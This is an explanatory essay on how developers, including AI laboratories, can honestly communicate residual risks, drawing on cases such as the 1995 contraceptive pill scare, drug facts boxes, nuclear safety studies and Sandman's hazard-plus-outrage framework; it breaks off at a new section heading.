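# How technology developers can explain risks they have not removed

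## What risk communication is and how it can fail

Risk communication is the exchange of information about a hazard between the people who create or manage it and the people it may affect. It includes the leaflet in a box of pills, the public meeting about a planned waste plant, and the safety documents that AI companies publish with their models. The field developed mostly around nuclear power, chemicals and medicines, where companies and regulators had to tell the public about dangers they had reduced but could not remove.

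An imaginary company sells software that ambulance services use to sort emergency calls by urgency. In the first tests, the software put 3 urgent calls in every 1,000 into the slow queue. The engineers found one cause and retrained the software, which brought the figure down to 1 in 1,000, but they don't know how to get it lower. All the test calls came from two cities, so they also don't know how well the software will work with accents from elsewhere. It goes live in a third city next month, and somebody at the company has to write a paragraph about it for the residents.

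The European Union's AI Act requires a similar sequence of steps for systems it classes as high-risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 9* page. The provider identifies the risks, designs out those it can, adds controls for those it cannot eliminate, tests the system against thresholds set in advance, and gives information to the deployer (here, the ambulance service). The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", but the article does not specify who judges this or how to write to the callers.

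### Risk, uncertainty and trust

Specialists have never agreed on one definition of risk. *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary* (Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues, 2018) lists seven and describes a single agreed set as unrealistic. Most of the seven combine how bad an activity's consequences could be for something people value with how uncertain those consequences are. Residual risk is the risk that remains despite all the safety measures in use. The *Vulnerability (degree)* page of IADC's drilling lexicon reproduces an example from the US Department of Homeland Security, in which extra patrols make trespassing less likely but the outside doors are still unlocked.

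One of the glossary's ways of describing a risk, (C′, Q, K), is useful for the company's paragraph. C′ is a specified consequence, Q is a measure of how uncertain it is (usually a probability), and K is the background knowledge behind both, including how strong that knowledge is. For the ambulance software, C′ is an urgent call being put in the slow queue, Q is 1 in 1,000, and K is a set of test calls from two cities. A competitor might get the same Q from ten years of live use in forty cities. Anyone who saw only the two probabilities would think the products equally well understood.

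If the third city has 20,000 urgent calls a year, the company should expect about 20 of them to go into the slow queue. This is an absolute risk, which is the number of people out of a stated total who will come to harm in a stated time. Relative risk is one group's risk divided by another's. Callers under the retrained software run a third of the risk they would have run under the old version, but that would also be true if the old risk had been 3 in a million. The expected 20 is an average, and it would be the same whether the misplaced calls were scattered over a year or all came on the night of a flood.

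Uncertainty is what is not known about a quantity or a claim, whether the writer states it as a range or in words. The company is uncertain about accents, and more testing would reduce that uncertainty, but the company still could not tell a particular caller whether her call will go wrong.

Aven and colleagues define "safe" as "without unacceptable risk". A company that calls its product safe is therefore reporting a judgement about what risk people should accept, along with whatever it measured.

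Residents should believe what the company says only if it is trustworthy, meaning that it deserves to be believed. Trust means being believed. Residents can give or withhold it, and giving it benefits them only when it is well placed. In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill complains that public debate focuses on trust and neglects trustworthiness, partly because polls can easily survey attitudes. In a 2007 British poll, for example, 90% of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% said the same of journalists, but these figures can't show whether a particular doctor should be believed. Trustworthiness is much harder to establish because untrustworthy people have to hide what they are. O'Neill argues that readers need evidence they can use about a speaker's honesty, competence, reliability and motives.

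### Over-reassurance and alarm

The company's message over-reassures people if it leaves them believing a risk is smaller or better understood than the evidence shows, and alarms them if it leaves them believing the risk is larger or more certain. "Our software has passed rigorous testing" would probably over-reassure, because most readers will assume the testing covered their own city. A resident who reads that "AI may misroute your emergency call" and drives his father to hospital instead of calling may put him in more danger than the software would have.

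Both definitions compare a belief with the evidence, and neither depends on how anyone feels. Suppose one resident had assumed that computers never make this kind of mistake. Reading "1 in 1,000" makes her more worried. Her neighbour had assumed that the software gets one call in ten wrong, so the same figure reassures him. The message has worked for both of them because their beliefs now fit the evidence, though a survey might show no change in the street's average level of worry.

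This is why calm is a poor goal. If a company wants to keep residents calm, its most effective message is one that hides the problem, and residents will then have no reason to ask whether a human dispatcher double-checks the queue. Worry is no better as a goal, because it can frighten people away from things that help them. O'Neill gives an example of each mistake: savers who trusted Bernard Madoff with their money, and parents who refused the MMR vaccine because they wrongly believed it was riskier than measles. In her talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she describes the goal as trust "intelligently placed and intelligently refused".

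*Five rules for evidence communication* (Blastland, Freeman and colleagues, 2020) takes a similar position. Its first rule is "Inform, not persuade". Other rules, as listed in *Be clear, be trustworthy* (Freiberger and Thomas, 2023), call for disclosing uncertainties and stating how good the evidence is.

Experts often disagree about what the evidence shows. When they do, a belief that fits the evidence has to include the disagreement, and a reader who concludes that the matter is settled, either way, has been misled. People who agree on the size of a risk can also disagree about whether to accept it. For example, two residents can both believe the risk is "1 in 1,000" and vote differently on the contract.

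The decision scientist Baruch Fischhoff (1995) points out in *Risk Perception and Communication Unplugged* that suspicious people also adjust a published estimate up or down to cancel the bias they expect in it. A resident who thinks companies understate risks may read 1 in 1,000 as 5 in 1,000, while another who thinks lawyers make companies overstate every danger may read it as next to nothing. The same honest number can therefore alarm one reader and over-reassure another. People who have only ever heard confident experts may also mistake an open statement of uncertainty for evasion.

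### Fischhoff's eight stages

Most of Fischhoff's essay is a history of the field in eight developmental stages. At each stage, practitioners believe that one more thing is "all we have to do". He calls the account speculative and even confessional, and nobody had documented the history systematically. He wrote it because new industries keep discovering that they have a risk problem, and he expected them to repeat earlier mistakes in the same order.

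The first belief is that experts only have to get the numbers right. The ambulance company's engineers are at this stage while they retrain the software and talk to nobody. Fischhoff grants that quiet, diligent work is often enough and that many risks never attract attention. If one does, the earlier silence looks suspicious. The numbers may also be less certain than the people who work with them remember. Fischhoff calls even the most sophisticated risk analyses "exercises in disciplined guesswork".

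Experts then tell people the numbers, usually in much the same form as they produced them. People who can't understand the figures may think the experts are confusing them on purpose. The figures also reflect value judgments. If analysts count years of life lost instead of deaths, hazards that kill the young rank higher. In early research, experts and laypeople could agree on how many people a technology killed in an average year and still disagree about how risky it was, perhaps because laypeople gave more weight to possible catastrophes.

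The third stage is explaining what the numbers mean, and the main lesson is to focus on those that affect the reader's decision. Fischhoff describes work by J. F. Merz, who modelled patients' decisions about an operation on a neck artery and found that only a few of its many possible side effects made any practical difference to the choice. Fischhoff concludes that doctors should hide nothing, but that their main duty is to make sure patients understand those few. Some readers want an explanation of how the hazard works instead of estimates. For them, Fischhoff's group developed the "mental models" approach, in which researchers draw a diagram of the hazard as scientists understand it, interview laypeople about their beliefs, compare the two, and write material that fills the gaps and corrects the errors.

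The company next tries to show people that they have accepted similar risks before. This tends to backfire, because people accept a risk for its benefits. In the fifth stage, the company therefore tries to show them that the risk is a good deal. It now has to estimate benefits as carefully as risks, and to acknowledge that people who bear a risk have a right to compensation. Wording starts to matter a great deal, because "a doubled risk" and "a rise from 0.000001 to 0.000002" can describe the same change but seem to call for quite different compensation. If the benefits don't justify the risks, rewording won't help, but comparing the two may push the company to redesign the product.

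The sixth belief is that treating people nicely is enough. Audiences do judge a speaker before they have worked through the message, and they fear that someone who is rude to them also means to exclude them. Training speakers helps, if only because audiences can mistake stage fright for discomfort about the facts. But smooth delivery makes matters worse when the message has little content.

When experts are merely polite, the public can still say only that it doesn't understand or doesn't believe them. At the seventh stage, the experts make people partners. Laypeople often know things that the analysts need. The dispatchers in the third city, for example, might know which callers tend to play down a heart attack. Asking them early is useful because their answers can still change what the engineers measure.

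The last stage is "all of the above". Later skills build on the earlier ones without replacing them, so a company with a good citizens' panel still needs correct numbers. At best, Fischhoff hoped for "fewer, but better conflicts". Several of his lessons rest more on practitioners' experience than on measurement, as he acknowledges about risk comparisons, and they are best read as an expert's hypotheses.

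### From messages to an exchange

The idea of partnership had official backing before Fischhoff wrote his history. *Improving Risk Communication*, a 1989 report by a US National Research Council committee on which he sat, rejected the usual picture of experts sending messages to non-experts. It kept the term "risk message" for what a source sends out, and redefined risk communication as an interactive process in which individuals, groups and institutions exchange information and opinion. Fischhoff gives one reason in *Risk*, a guide he wrote as an appendix to the report. He argues that few controversies about a hazard are only about the size of the risk, and that many are really about who benefits or who holds power, which no message about probabilities can settle.

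The National Research Council committee also changed the test of success. It held that communication succeeds if it raises people's understanding and satisfies them that they are adequately informed within the limits of available knowledge. The older test was whether readers came to share the sender's opinion. The committee's test does not require agreement, because people with different interests can understand a risk equally well and still want different things. Satisfaction alone is weak evidence of success, since over-reassured readers are satisfied too. The committee added that openness does not ordinarily give outsiders the right to decide, and that an organisation should tell them so at the start.

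Practice changed slowly. Eight years later, most risk communication still centred on providing information and education, according to a chapter in *Food Chemical Risk Analysis* (1997), edited by D. R. Tennant.

### What AI developers publish

AI companies are a late case of Fischhoff's new industry. They already publish a good deal about the dangers of their own products, in several forms:

- System cards, which accompany a model and report its tests, safeguards and known failings.
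- Safety frameworks, which are policies on which dangerous capabilities call for which safeguards.
- Risk reports, which assess how much danger the developer thinks its models pose with the safeguards in place.
- Incident reports, which describe what went wrong in a particular case and how the developer responded.
- Executives' essays, in which the head of a company argues in his own name about where the technology is going.
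- Stock-market filings, which tell investors what could damage the business.

Some of these include findings from an outside evaluator, an organization that the developer does not own and that tests the model or reviews the developer's safety claims.

Lessons from drugs and reactors apply only partly to these documents. One reason is that AI developers have few base rates, or figures for how often a harm has occurred in a known number of past cases. A drug maker gets a base rate by counting side effects in its trials, and the imaginary ambulance company has one too. For the harms that worry people most about general-purpose models, such as help with building a weapon, developers have laboratory tests and a small number of incidents, which are hard to turn into a rate like "1 in 1,000".

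AI also changes faster than drugs, whose molecules stay the same from year to year, or nuclear reactors, which run for decades. Developers replace their leading models within months and change the safeguards in between, so a system card can be out of date before outsiders finish checking it.

People also disagree about what the worst case is. Nuclear engineers use fault trees, diagrams of the events that must occur for a particular accident to happen. Fischhoff notes that the resulting probabilities are typically quite imprecise, but at least the parties can argue over the same accident. With AI, some informed people think the worst outcome is a bad run of fraud and faulty software, while others think it is human extinction. Even for older technologies, Fischhoff found that firm estimates of catastrophic potential were especially hard to get, and he treated how much weight to give that potential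 as a question of public policy.

Developers who have to explain a remaining risk, whether at an ambulance-software company or an AI laboratory, will find four conflicting pieces of advice. They can give people the numbers, deal first with distrust and anger or what the consultant Peter Sandman calls outrage, give the public a part in the decision, or say less. By outrage, Sandman means everything other than expected harm that makes people upset about a risk, such as secrecy or lack of choice.

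## Give people the numbers

The advice to give people the numbers assumes that people can judge a risk when given the right quantities in a usable form, and that when they misjudge one, the writer of the message is usually at fault. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (2009), in *Making sense of health statistics*, blames most statistical illiteracy on unclear presentation, which he thinks is often meant to manipulate people.

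In a study of 150 gynaecologists, a third misunderstood what it means for breast screening to reduce risk by 25%. Most of that third believed that screening 1,000 women would save 250 of them from dying of breast cancer, when the best estimate was about 1. These were specialists with years of training, so ignorance of medicine can't explain the mistake. Few of them would have made it if the benefit had been given as "1 woman in 1,000".

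Readers will also read difficult material if they care about it. Covello and Sandman (2001), in *Risk communication*, note that motivated people without high-school diplomas can work through a technical 300-page environmental report and find the one paragraph that undermines it. They think explaining data helps most with a hazard like radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses, because the danger is large, few people argue about it, and householders can act on what they learn. They don't expect better data to help much with an audience that is already furious.

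### The pill that doubled the risk

On 19 October 1995 the Committee on Safety of Medicines, which advised the British government, warned that "third-generation" contraceptive pills doubled the risk of thrombosis (a blood clot in a vein) compared with older pills. Gigerenzer gives the rates behind the warning. Of every 7,000 women who took the older pills, 1 had a clot. Of every 7,000 who took the newer ones, 2 did. Two correct calculations follow:

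- Relative risk: 2/7,000 ÷ 1/7,000 = 2, a rise of 100%.
- Absolute increase: 2/7,000 − 1/7,000 = 1/7,000, a rise of about 0.014 percentage points.

The 7,000 cancels out of the division, so a reader who hears only "double" has no way to get it back.

Officials had the rates before the announcement. According to a minister's written answer in Hansard (1996), the record of the British Parliament, estimates available by 13 October put the risk at about 15 clots a year per 100,000 women on the older pills and 30 on the newer ones. These figures match Gigerenzer's after rounding. A million women taking the newer pills for a year would have had about 150 more clots than on the older ones, perhaps two or three of them fatal. Women had good reason to want to know this, but no good reason to stop taking the pill overnight, and the committee advised them not to.

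Many women stopped anyway. According to British Pregnancy Advisory Service figures reported in The Independent, 41% stopped immediately and 61% did not finish their course. The service provides abortions, so it probably sees an unrepresentative group, and the share among all users may have been much lower. Gigerenzer cites an estimate of 13,000 additional abortions in England and Wales in the following year. Laurance (1997), in *Health*, put the figure at 10,000, along with 30,000 extra conceptions.

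The preliminary discussion paper *Health Information and Health Outcomes* (Del Bono, Francesconi and Best, 2011) compared the months before and after the warning with the same months a year earlier. It estimated that conceptions rose by about 7% and abortions by about 9%, mostly among women under 25 and poorer women. It found no similar rise after October 1996 or October 1997, which makes a seasonal explanation unlikely.

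Gigerenzer believes there would have been no such panic if the committee and the media had reported the absolute increase. That is plausible, but much else went wrong that week. MPs complained that family doctors had to rely on the television news for information, and that the official helpline was engaged all day on the Friday (Hansard, 1995). Stephen Dorrell, the health secretary, replied that the message had been straightforward: the newer pills carried about half the thrombosis risk of pregnancy, and women should keep taking them until they had seen a doctor.

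But "half the risk of pregnancy" is also a relative risk, and it gave no better idea of the size of the danger than "double" did. It also left out the option many women had of switching to an older pill. Alice Mahon, the MP for Halifax, said the women who had contacted her were frightened. She told Dorrell, "Never mind messing about with statistics," and asked for either complete reassurance or the withdrawal of the pills.

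The European medicines regulator later published rates that cover the choice. These come from EMEA's *Combined oral contraceptives and venous thromboembolism* (2001):

| Group | Venous clots |
|---|---|
| Women aged 15–44 not taking a combined pill | 5–10 per 100,000 a year |
| Women taking older pills | about 20 per 100,000 a year |
| Women taking newer pills | about 30–40 per 100,000 a year |
| Pregnant women | about 60 per 100,000 pregnancies |

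By then the regulator's best estimate of the relative risk was between 1.5 and 2, so the original "double" was at the top of the range. A woman who reads the table can see that an older pill would lower her risk, that an unplanned pregnancy would raise it, and that every figure is small. The person who draws up such a table still chooses which rows to include. Ann Furedi, who had studied the scare, argued in The Independent's *Health* section that the government could just as well have announced the 1995 findings as good news, because even the newer pills were safer than anyone had realised.

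### Drug facts boxes

Pharmaceutical companies use relative figures in advertisements to make benefits look large. *The Drug Facts Box* (Schwartz and Woloshin, 2013) gives the example of an advertisement claiming that Lipitor, a cholesterol drug, "cuts the risk of stroke by nearly half", when the risk fell from 2.8% to 1.5% over four years. Most advertisements gave no figures for benefits. They always included side effects, though often in overwhelmingly long lists. Medical journals sometimes played harms down. Two articles called the antipsychotic Abilify "well tolerated" when 25% of patients taking it developed akathisia, a severe inability to keep still, compared with 4% of those on placebo.

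Schwartz and Woloshin, both physicians, designed a one-page alternative. Its main feature is a table that gives the chance of each good and bad outcome with and without the drug, using data from the US Food and Drug Administration's reviews.

They tested the box in two randomised national trials. Dartmouth Medicine describes the first, in which 109 people saw advertisements for two heartburn drugs with a facts box for each. A control group of 122 saw the same advertisements with the standard list of risks and side effects. The drugs had invented names but real data, and one was clearly better. In the box group, 70% correctly said the better drug was "a lot more effective", compared with 8% of the controls. When the researchers asked which drug they would take for bothersome heartburn, 68% of the box group and 31% of the controls chose the better one.

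The second trial used drugs that prevent heart disease, where the benefit is harder to see because most people who take them would have stayed well anyway. Of the people given the box, 72% could say how much a statin reduced the risk, compared with 9% of those without it. Most people without the box overestimated the benefit, many by a factor of ten or more.

These effects are very large, but the control groups had not seen the benefit figures. The trials therefore show that people can use numbers when they get them, but not how much the table itself helps. *Risk communication in tables versus text* (Brick, McDowell and Freeman, 2020) tested the effect of the table separately. It randomly assigned 2,305 UK residents to read about antibiotics for children's ear infections or flu vaccines for older adults, either in a table or in prose with the same figures, and then asked them 12 questions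 with the material still in view. Readers of the table got 79.6% right and readers of the prose got 69.7%. Layout matters, but prose also worked fairly well when it contained the numbers.

Brick and colleagues found that the table helped people at every level of numeracy, and perhaps helped those at the lowest level most, although they did not design the trial to test this. Memory was a bigger obstacle than numeracy. Six weeks later, without the material in front of them, both groups got fewer than a third of the answers right, and almost nobody could recall an exact figure. A company that reads out its failure rate at a public meeting should therefore also give residents a written copy to keep.

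The format did not affect trust or which treatment people would recommend. That is an acceptable result if the aim is belief that fits the evidence, since the readers understood more and could still weigh the benefits and harms for themselves. But these readers had no dispute with whoever had supplied the figures. The survey company had also accidentally left out the sources, and a few participants complained that they couldn't tell whether to trust the information without them.

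American regulators have been slow to act on this evidence. By 2013 the FDA had told Congress that it needed at least three to five more years to decide about facts boxes. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* (2026) still recommends putting benefits and harms side by side, and reproduces a box for aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug. The box reports that the two main trials, taken together, found no meaningful difference from placebo in memory, reasoning or functioning, and gives figures for harms such as brain swelling.

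### What "common" means

European medicine leaflets describe side effects with everyday words that have official frequencies. A "very common" side effect affects at least 1 user in 10, a "common" one between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, an "uncommon" one between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and a "rare" one between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. Anything less frequent is "very rare". Few patients know this scale, so most interpret the words in their own way.

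Knapp, Raynor and Berry (2004), in *Comparison of two methods of presenting risk information to patients about the side effects of medicines*, tested the words "common" and "rare" on 120 patients taking statins. Patients who read that constipation was a "common" side effect put its likelihood at about 34% on average, while those who read the actual figure, 2.5%, put it at about 8%. For pancreatitis, a dangerous inflammation of the pancreas, patients who read "rare" estimated about 18% on average, and those who read 0.04% estimated about 2%.

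The words led patients to believe that the risk was many times larger than it was. A patient who thinks that a heart drug has an 18% chance of damaging her pancreas may sensibly refuse it. The numbers worked much better, but patients who had read 0.04% still gave an estimate about fifty times too high, perhaps because people rarely have to think about quantities that small.

Percentages can also confuse people when it is unclear what they refer to. Gigerenzer and Edwards, in *Simple tools for understanding risks*, identify the probability of a single event as a common source of confusion. If the ambulance company tells a resident that she faces "a 0.1% chance of misrouting", she may wonder whether that means 0.1% of her calls, 0.1% of all calls, or that the software breaks down on 0.1% of days. It would be much clearer to say, "Of every 1,000 urgent calls, 1 goes into the slow queue."

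Leaflets also tend to leave out what would have happened without the drug. *Alternative package leaflets improve people's understanding of drug side effects* (2018) describes a search of 5,644 citations that found no research on whether readers can tell if a drug causes the symptoms listed in its leaflet. In the ear-infection table that Brick and colleagues used, 26 of every 100 children on antibiotics had vomiting, diarrhoea, a rash or something similar, compared with 19 of every 100 who took a sugar pill. A parent who saw only the 26 would blame the antibiotic for nearly four times as many cases as it caused.

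### Reactors and meteorites

Drug makers can count side effects, but nuclear engineers in the 1970s had to estimate the frequency of a catastrophe that had never happened. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the best-known attempt, the *Reactor Safety Study*, in October 1975. The team, led by the MIT engineer Norman Rasmussen, identified events that might start an accident, traced what would follow if each safety system worked or failed, and multiplied the probabilities along each path.

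If a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation and the emergency pump fails 1 time in 100, the reactor will lose both about once in 100,000 years. A second pump of the same quality reduces this to once in 10 million years, but only if the two pumps fail independently. If both depend on the same power cable, the second may add very little protection. In March 1975, for example, a worker using a candle to look for air leaks at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to cables that served several safety systems.

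The study's executive summary compared the results with other risks. It put an average American's yearly chance of dying at about 1 in 4,000 from motor vehicles, 1 in 2 million from lightning and 1 in 5 billion from an accident at any of 100 reactors. A graph put the chance of those reactors killing 1,000 people in an accident close to the chance of a meteorite killing that many.

The commission then asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study, and the group reported in 1978. It praised the method and wanted regulators to use it more widely. But it could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, and it concluded that the study had greatly understated their uncertainty. It said the study's executive summary described the report poorly and that people had misused the summary in arguments about reactor safety. In January 1979, about ten weeks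 before the accident at Three Mile Island, the commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the study's estimate of overall risk reliable.

The summary gave the public the consequence and its probability (C′ and Q in the Society for Risk Analysis's notation) but left out most of the knowledge behind them (K). A reader could reasonably conclude that engineers understood reactor accidents about as well as insurers understand car crashes. Even if 1 in 5 billion was right, the summary was too reassuring because it made the figure seem better understood than it was. Using numbers made the problem worse here, since a claim that accidents were "very unlikely" would at least have sounded vague.

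### Publishing a limit above zero

After leading a long public inquiry into a proposed nuclear reactor at Sizewell, on the Suffolk coast, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that the British authorities publish the level of risk they regarded as tolerable. The Health and Safety Executive did so in 1988, in *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations*, and revised the document in 1992.

*The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* set the highest tolerable risk of death at 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 a year for the public near any large industrial plant. It proposed a stricter limit of 1 in 100,000 a year for the public near a new nuclear station. It classed risks below about 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable. Between that level and the upper limit, an operator had to keep reducing the risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than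 it was worth.

These figures are uncomfortable to publish, because a town of 10,000 people who all faced the maximum risk from a large plant would expect one death a year. The Executive defended the limits by distinguishing "tolerable" from "acceptable". People who tolerate a risk live with it for the sake of some benefit and are confident that somebody is controlling it properly, but they can still object to it and press for it to be reduced.

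A published limit gives critics something specific to attack. They can argue that 1 in 10,000 is too high or that a particular plant exceeds it, and each argument needs different evidence. The meteorite graph combined the two questions by presenting an estimate in a way that led readers to conclude they ought to accept the risk. A limit doesn't make the estimates any better, though, so an operator who understates his uncertainty can still appear to meet it.

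Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* reports that government agencies commonly define acceptable levels of risk for nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines, while AI developers mostly govern themselves.

### Why comparisons backfire

Very small numbers mean little by themselves, so developers may want to compare the risk with a more familiar one. Fischhoff describes the usual comparison as a claim that the technology someone is promoting is no riskier than something the audience already does, with the implied question "so why not accept it?" Unlike meteorites, reactors have people who promote and profit from them, and the public can vote to have fewer. Someone who objects to a reactor near her house may care about exactly these differences, and will notice that a comparison with meteorites leaves them out.

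Vincent Covello, Peter Sandman and Paul Slovic wrote the standard advice in 1988, in a manual for managers of chemical plants. They ranked types of comparison by how well they expected the public to receive them. Comparisons of the same risk at two times, or of a risk with an official standard, ranked near the top. They put comparisons between unrelated risks, such as living near a plant and smoking, at the bottom. They included tables of everyday risks but warned repeatedly, in capital letters, that using them for comparisons could severely damage a manager's credibility.

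Nobody tested this advice for a couple of years. Then Roth, Morgan and colleagues (1990), in *What Do We Know About Making Risk Comparisons?*, asked four quite different groups of people how acceptable they found 14 of the manual's examples of good and bad comparisons. Their answers did not correlate with the manual's ranking.

The study undermines the confidence with which experts predict an audience's reaction, but it doesn't show that the meteorite comparison is a good idea. People who judge sentences on paper may be more forgiving than people who hear them from the manager of a nearby plant, and readers can find a comparison acceptable and still be misled by it. A company that wants to use a comparison should test it on some of the people who will read it, and check what they believe afterwards as well as whether they liked it.

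Some comparisons do help people choose. The ambulance company could tell residents how often human dispatchers put urgent calls in the slow queue, since dispatchers are the alternative to its software. The comparison would favour the company only if the software made this mistake less often.

### When there is nothing to count

For the AI risks that worry people most, developers have no figures like those for the 7,000 women. If they only call the risk "low", readers will interpret the word as freely as they interpret "rare", but giving a single precise probability would repeat the mistake of the *Reactor Safety Study*.

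Risk analysts propose a third option: giving a probability, usually as a range, along with a judgement of how strong the knowledge behind it is. In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) explain how this might work for AI. If assessors put the chance that a model gives inaccurate information at between 25% and 50%, they are describing their own beliefs given what they know, not a measured frequency. They can make the range concrete by comparing it with coin tosses. Inaccurate information is at least as likely as two heads in a row, and at most as likely as heads on a single toss.

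They then rate their knowledge as strong, moderate or weak. Roger Flage and Terje Aven proposed criteria for this in 2009. Roughly, knowledge is strong if the assumptions are reasonable, reliable data are plentiful, experts broadly agree, and scientists understand the process well enough to predict it. It is weak if one or more of these conditions clearly fails.

Suppose a developer is about to release a model and wants to describe the risk that it will help someone without scientific training make a dangerous pathogen. The developer has scores from biology tests, results from a small experiment in which volunteers did laboratory tasks with and without the model, and results from attempts to bypass its safeguards. From these, its assessors judge that the chance of at least one such case in the first year is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. (These figures are invented.) The lower end is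 about as likely as tossing seventeen heads in a row, and the upper end is about as likely as tossing ten.

Against the criteria, their knowledge does badly. They have assumed that volunteers behave like attackers, they have no record of real cases to count, and experts disagree about whether written instructions or practical skill is the main obstacle. An honest public statement might read:

> We think the chance that our model, in its first year, helps an untrained person make a dangerous pathogen is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. Our knowledge is weak because nobody has counted real cases, our experiment was small, and experts disagree about how much practical skill an attacker would need. A larger laboratory trial could raise or lower this estimate.

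This is more useful than "low risk" because outsiders can see what the developer is relying on and which research would do most to change its mind. Wilson and colleagues add that weak knowledge doesn't necessarily make an assessment poor. Assessors who are open about how little data they have may have done better work than those who had more data but hid their assumptions.

Researchers are still far from making statements like this routinely. When Wilson and colleagues reviewed studies of bias in AI hiring tools, only one of 21 common metrics could express a probability, and 75% of the results included no estimate of how much they might vary. To show why variation matters, they use an American rule of thumb that a hiring process is unfair if it selects one group at less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group. Two tools can both average 85% on this measure, but the one with more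 variable results is much more likely to fall below 80%.

The proposal also needs testing. Wilson and colleagues report some consensus among specialists in its favour, but describe the best way to communicate risk as an open question. Like "common", "weak" has both an everyday and a technical meaning. Some readers may take "our knowledge is weak" to mean that the danger is weak, and others may take it as an admission that the developer doesn't know what it is doing. People seem to want this kind of information. Nearly 8% of those who left comments in the trial by Brick and colleagues remarked on the size of the studies, and many of them wrongly assumed that "out of 100 children" meant that researchers had studied only 100.

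A wide range is also convenient for a company because it is hard to prove wrong, but it limits what the company can claim. If a regulator set the tolerable chance of this kind of misuse at 1 in 10,000 a year, the imaginary developer's range would extend above and below that limit, so the developer could not honestly say that its model met it.

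## Deal with distrust and anger first

An estimate with an honest range helps only readers who are willing to believe it. Some specialists think many readers aren't, often for good reasons. They hold that people respond to how someone imposes and manages a risk, as well as to its size. If a company put a hazard near your house without asking you and has dodged your questions since, a clearer table from the same company won't help much, because you still have to trust its figures.

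MacGregor (1994), in *Risk Perception, Communication, and Community Relations*, calls the American plan to bury nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain in Nevada the outstanding failure of this kind. Experts strongly agreed that they could solve the technical problems, but the project stalled because its promoters had disregarded what Nevadans thought of it. People who live near such a site can't inspect the geology, and they rarely see much of how anyone manages the risk. Asking whether the managers seem honest and competent is therefore a sensible, though imperfect, way for them to judge the risk.

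People also care how a company reaches its decisions. In a 1986 study that MacGregor ran with the psychologist Paul Slovic, people judged several methods a manufacturer might use to decide whether to make a car or a drug safer. They found a method more acceptable if it was logical and if it took account of ethics and the people affected. They rated the quantitative methods fairly well on logic but less well on ethics and attention to the people affected.

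### Dread and unfamiliarity

Slovic and his colleagues had been studying what makes hazards frightening since the 1970s. They asked people to rate a long list of hazards on characteristics such as whether people choose to be exposed and whether many could die at once. Many of these ratings rise and fall together. In an analysis of 81 hazards that Slovic published in 1987, 15 characteristics reduced to two broad factors:

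- Dread is high when people see a hazard as uncontrollable, involuntary, unfairly distributed, fatal, and able to cause a catastrophe or harm future generations.
- Unfamiliarity is high when a hazard is new, people can't observe it or don't know they are exposed, the harm comes later, and scientists don't understand it well.

Reactor accidents and radioactive waste scored high on both dread and unfamiliarity, and bicycles scored low on both. Handguns were dreaded but familiar, while microwave ovens were unfamiliar but not much dreaded. According to MacGregor, people overestimate the deaths from hazards that score high on both and want stricter regulation of them. Overestimating the deaths is a mistake about the evidence, but wanting stricter regulation isn't necessarily one.

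Experts' values affect their judgments too. MacGregor describes a survey that gave 125 European toxicologists the same animal data on an unnamed chemical. Among those who disagreed that economic growth is necessary for a better quality of life, 53% thought the data showed that the chemical caused cancer and 4% thought the data showed that it didn't. Among those who agreed, the figures were 31% and 22%.

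These ratings show which characteristics correlate with worry, but they can't establish that dread causes it. They also leave out how a particular company behaves, because they cover hazards rather than companies. The ambulance company can do little about its software being new or callers being unable to see it working, but it can decide whether to answer their questions.

### How institutions and media change a risk

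In 1988 Roger Kasperson, Jeanne Kasperson, Slovic and several colleagues described what happens as news of a hazard spreads. Journalists, officials, campaigners and neighbours each select some of the information, interpret it and pass it on, which can make the risk seem larger or smaller. People who hear the news may then stop buying a product or demand a new law, and these reactions cause further damage and news coverage. The researchers called this process the social amplification of risk, or "attenuation" when it reduces concern.

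In 1987, scavengers in the Brazilian city of Goiânia broke open an abandoned radiotherapy machine and spread radioactive caesium. Four people died. More than 100,000 went for radiation checks, and some hotels elsewhere in Brazil turned away people from the region. Radon usually causes little alarm, because it is natural, invisible and nobody's fault. Covello and Sandman add that journalists favour stories with features that upset readers, such as cancer in children, and cover heart disease and diabetes much less.

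Amplification can bring people's beliefs about a risk closer to the evidence, although the word suggests that they are overreacting. A newspaper does this when it persuades people to test their houses for radon. People can also learn from a small accident. If the engineers take a week to explain a minor fault in the ambulance software, residents have good reason to expect other faults that nobody understands.

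In *The Outrage Industries*, Sandman tells managers that people become excessively outraged about a small hazard mostly because the organisation responsible for it is unresponsive and untrustworthy. Managers who hear about amplification tend to blame reporters and activists instead.

### Risk = hazard + outrage

Sandman coined the formula "Risk = Hazard + Outrage" in the mid-1980s. Hazard is the size of a possible harm multiplied by its probability. Outrage covers the rest. Covello and Sandman list 20 factors that contribute to it, including unfairness, lack of control, harm to children and distrust of whoever is in charge. Sandman told his former student Kendall in a magazine interview (*Risky Business*, 2003) that people who call something a serious risk mean some mixture of "This is likely to kill me" and "This really pisses me off."

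The formula describes how people use the word "risk", but nobody can calculate with it, because outrage has no unit, while hazard can be measured in deaths a year. Covello and Sandman write that, if the formula is taken literally, making a risk fairer or more voluntary makes it smaller. That is true only in their broad sense of "risk". If the ambulance company apologised for its secrecy and set up a residents' panel, 1 urgent call in 1,000 would still go into the slow queue. The formula also can't show whether angry people are wrong about the hazard.

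Sandman told Kendall that he gives different advice for different combinations:

| Hazard | Outrage | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Warn people, for example to get vaccinated against hepatitis B |
| Moderate | Moderate | Discuss the evidence with those who are interested |
| Low or moderate | High | Listen, admit faults and apologise ("outrage management") |
| High | High | Help people bear their fear and give them something useful to do, without calming them down |

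He put terrorism in New York in the last row, since New Yorkers ought to worry about it.

### Sandman's advice

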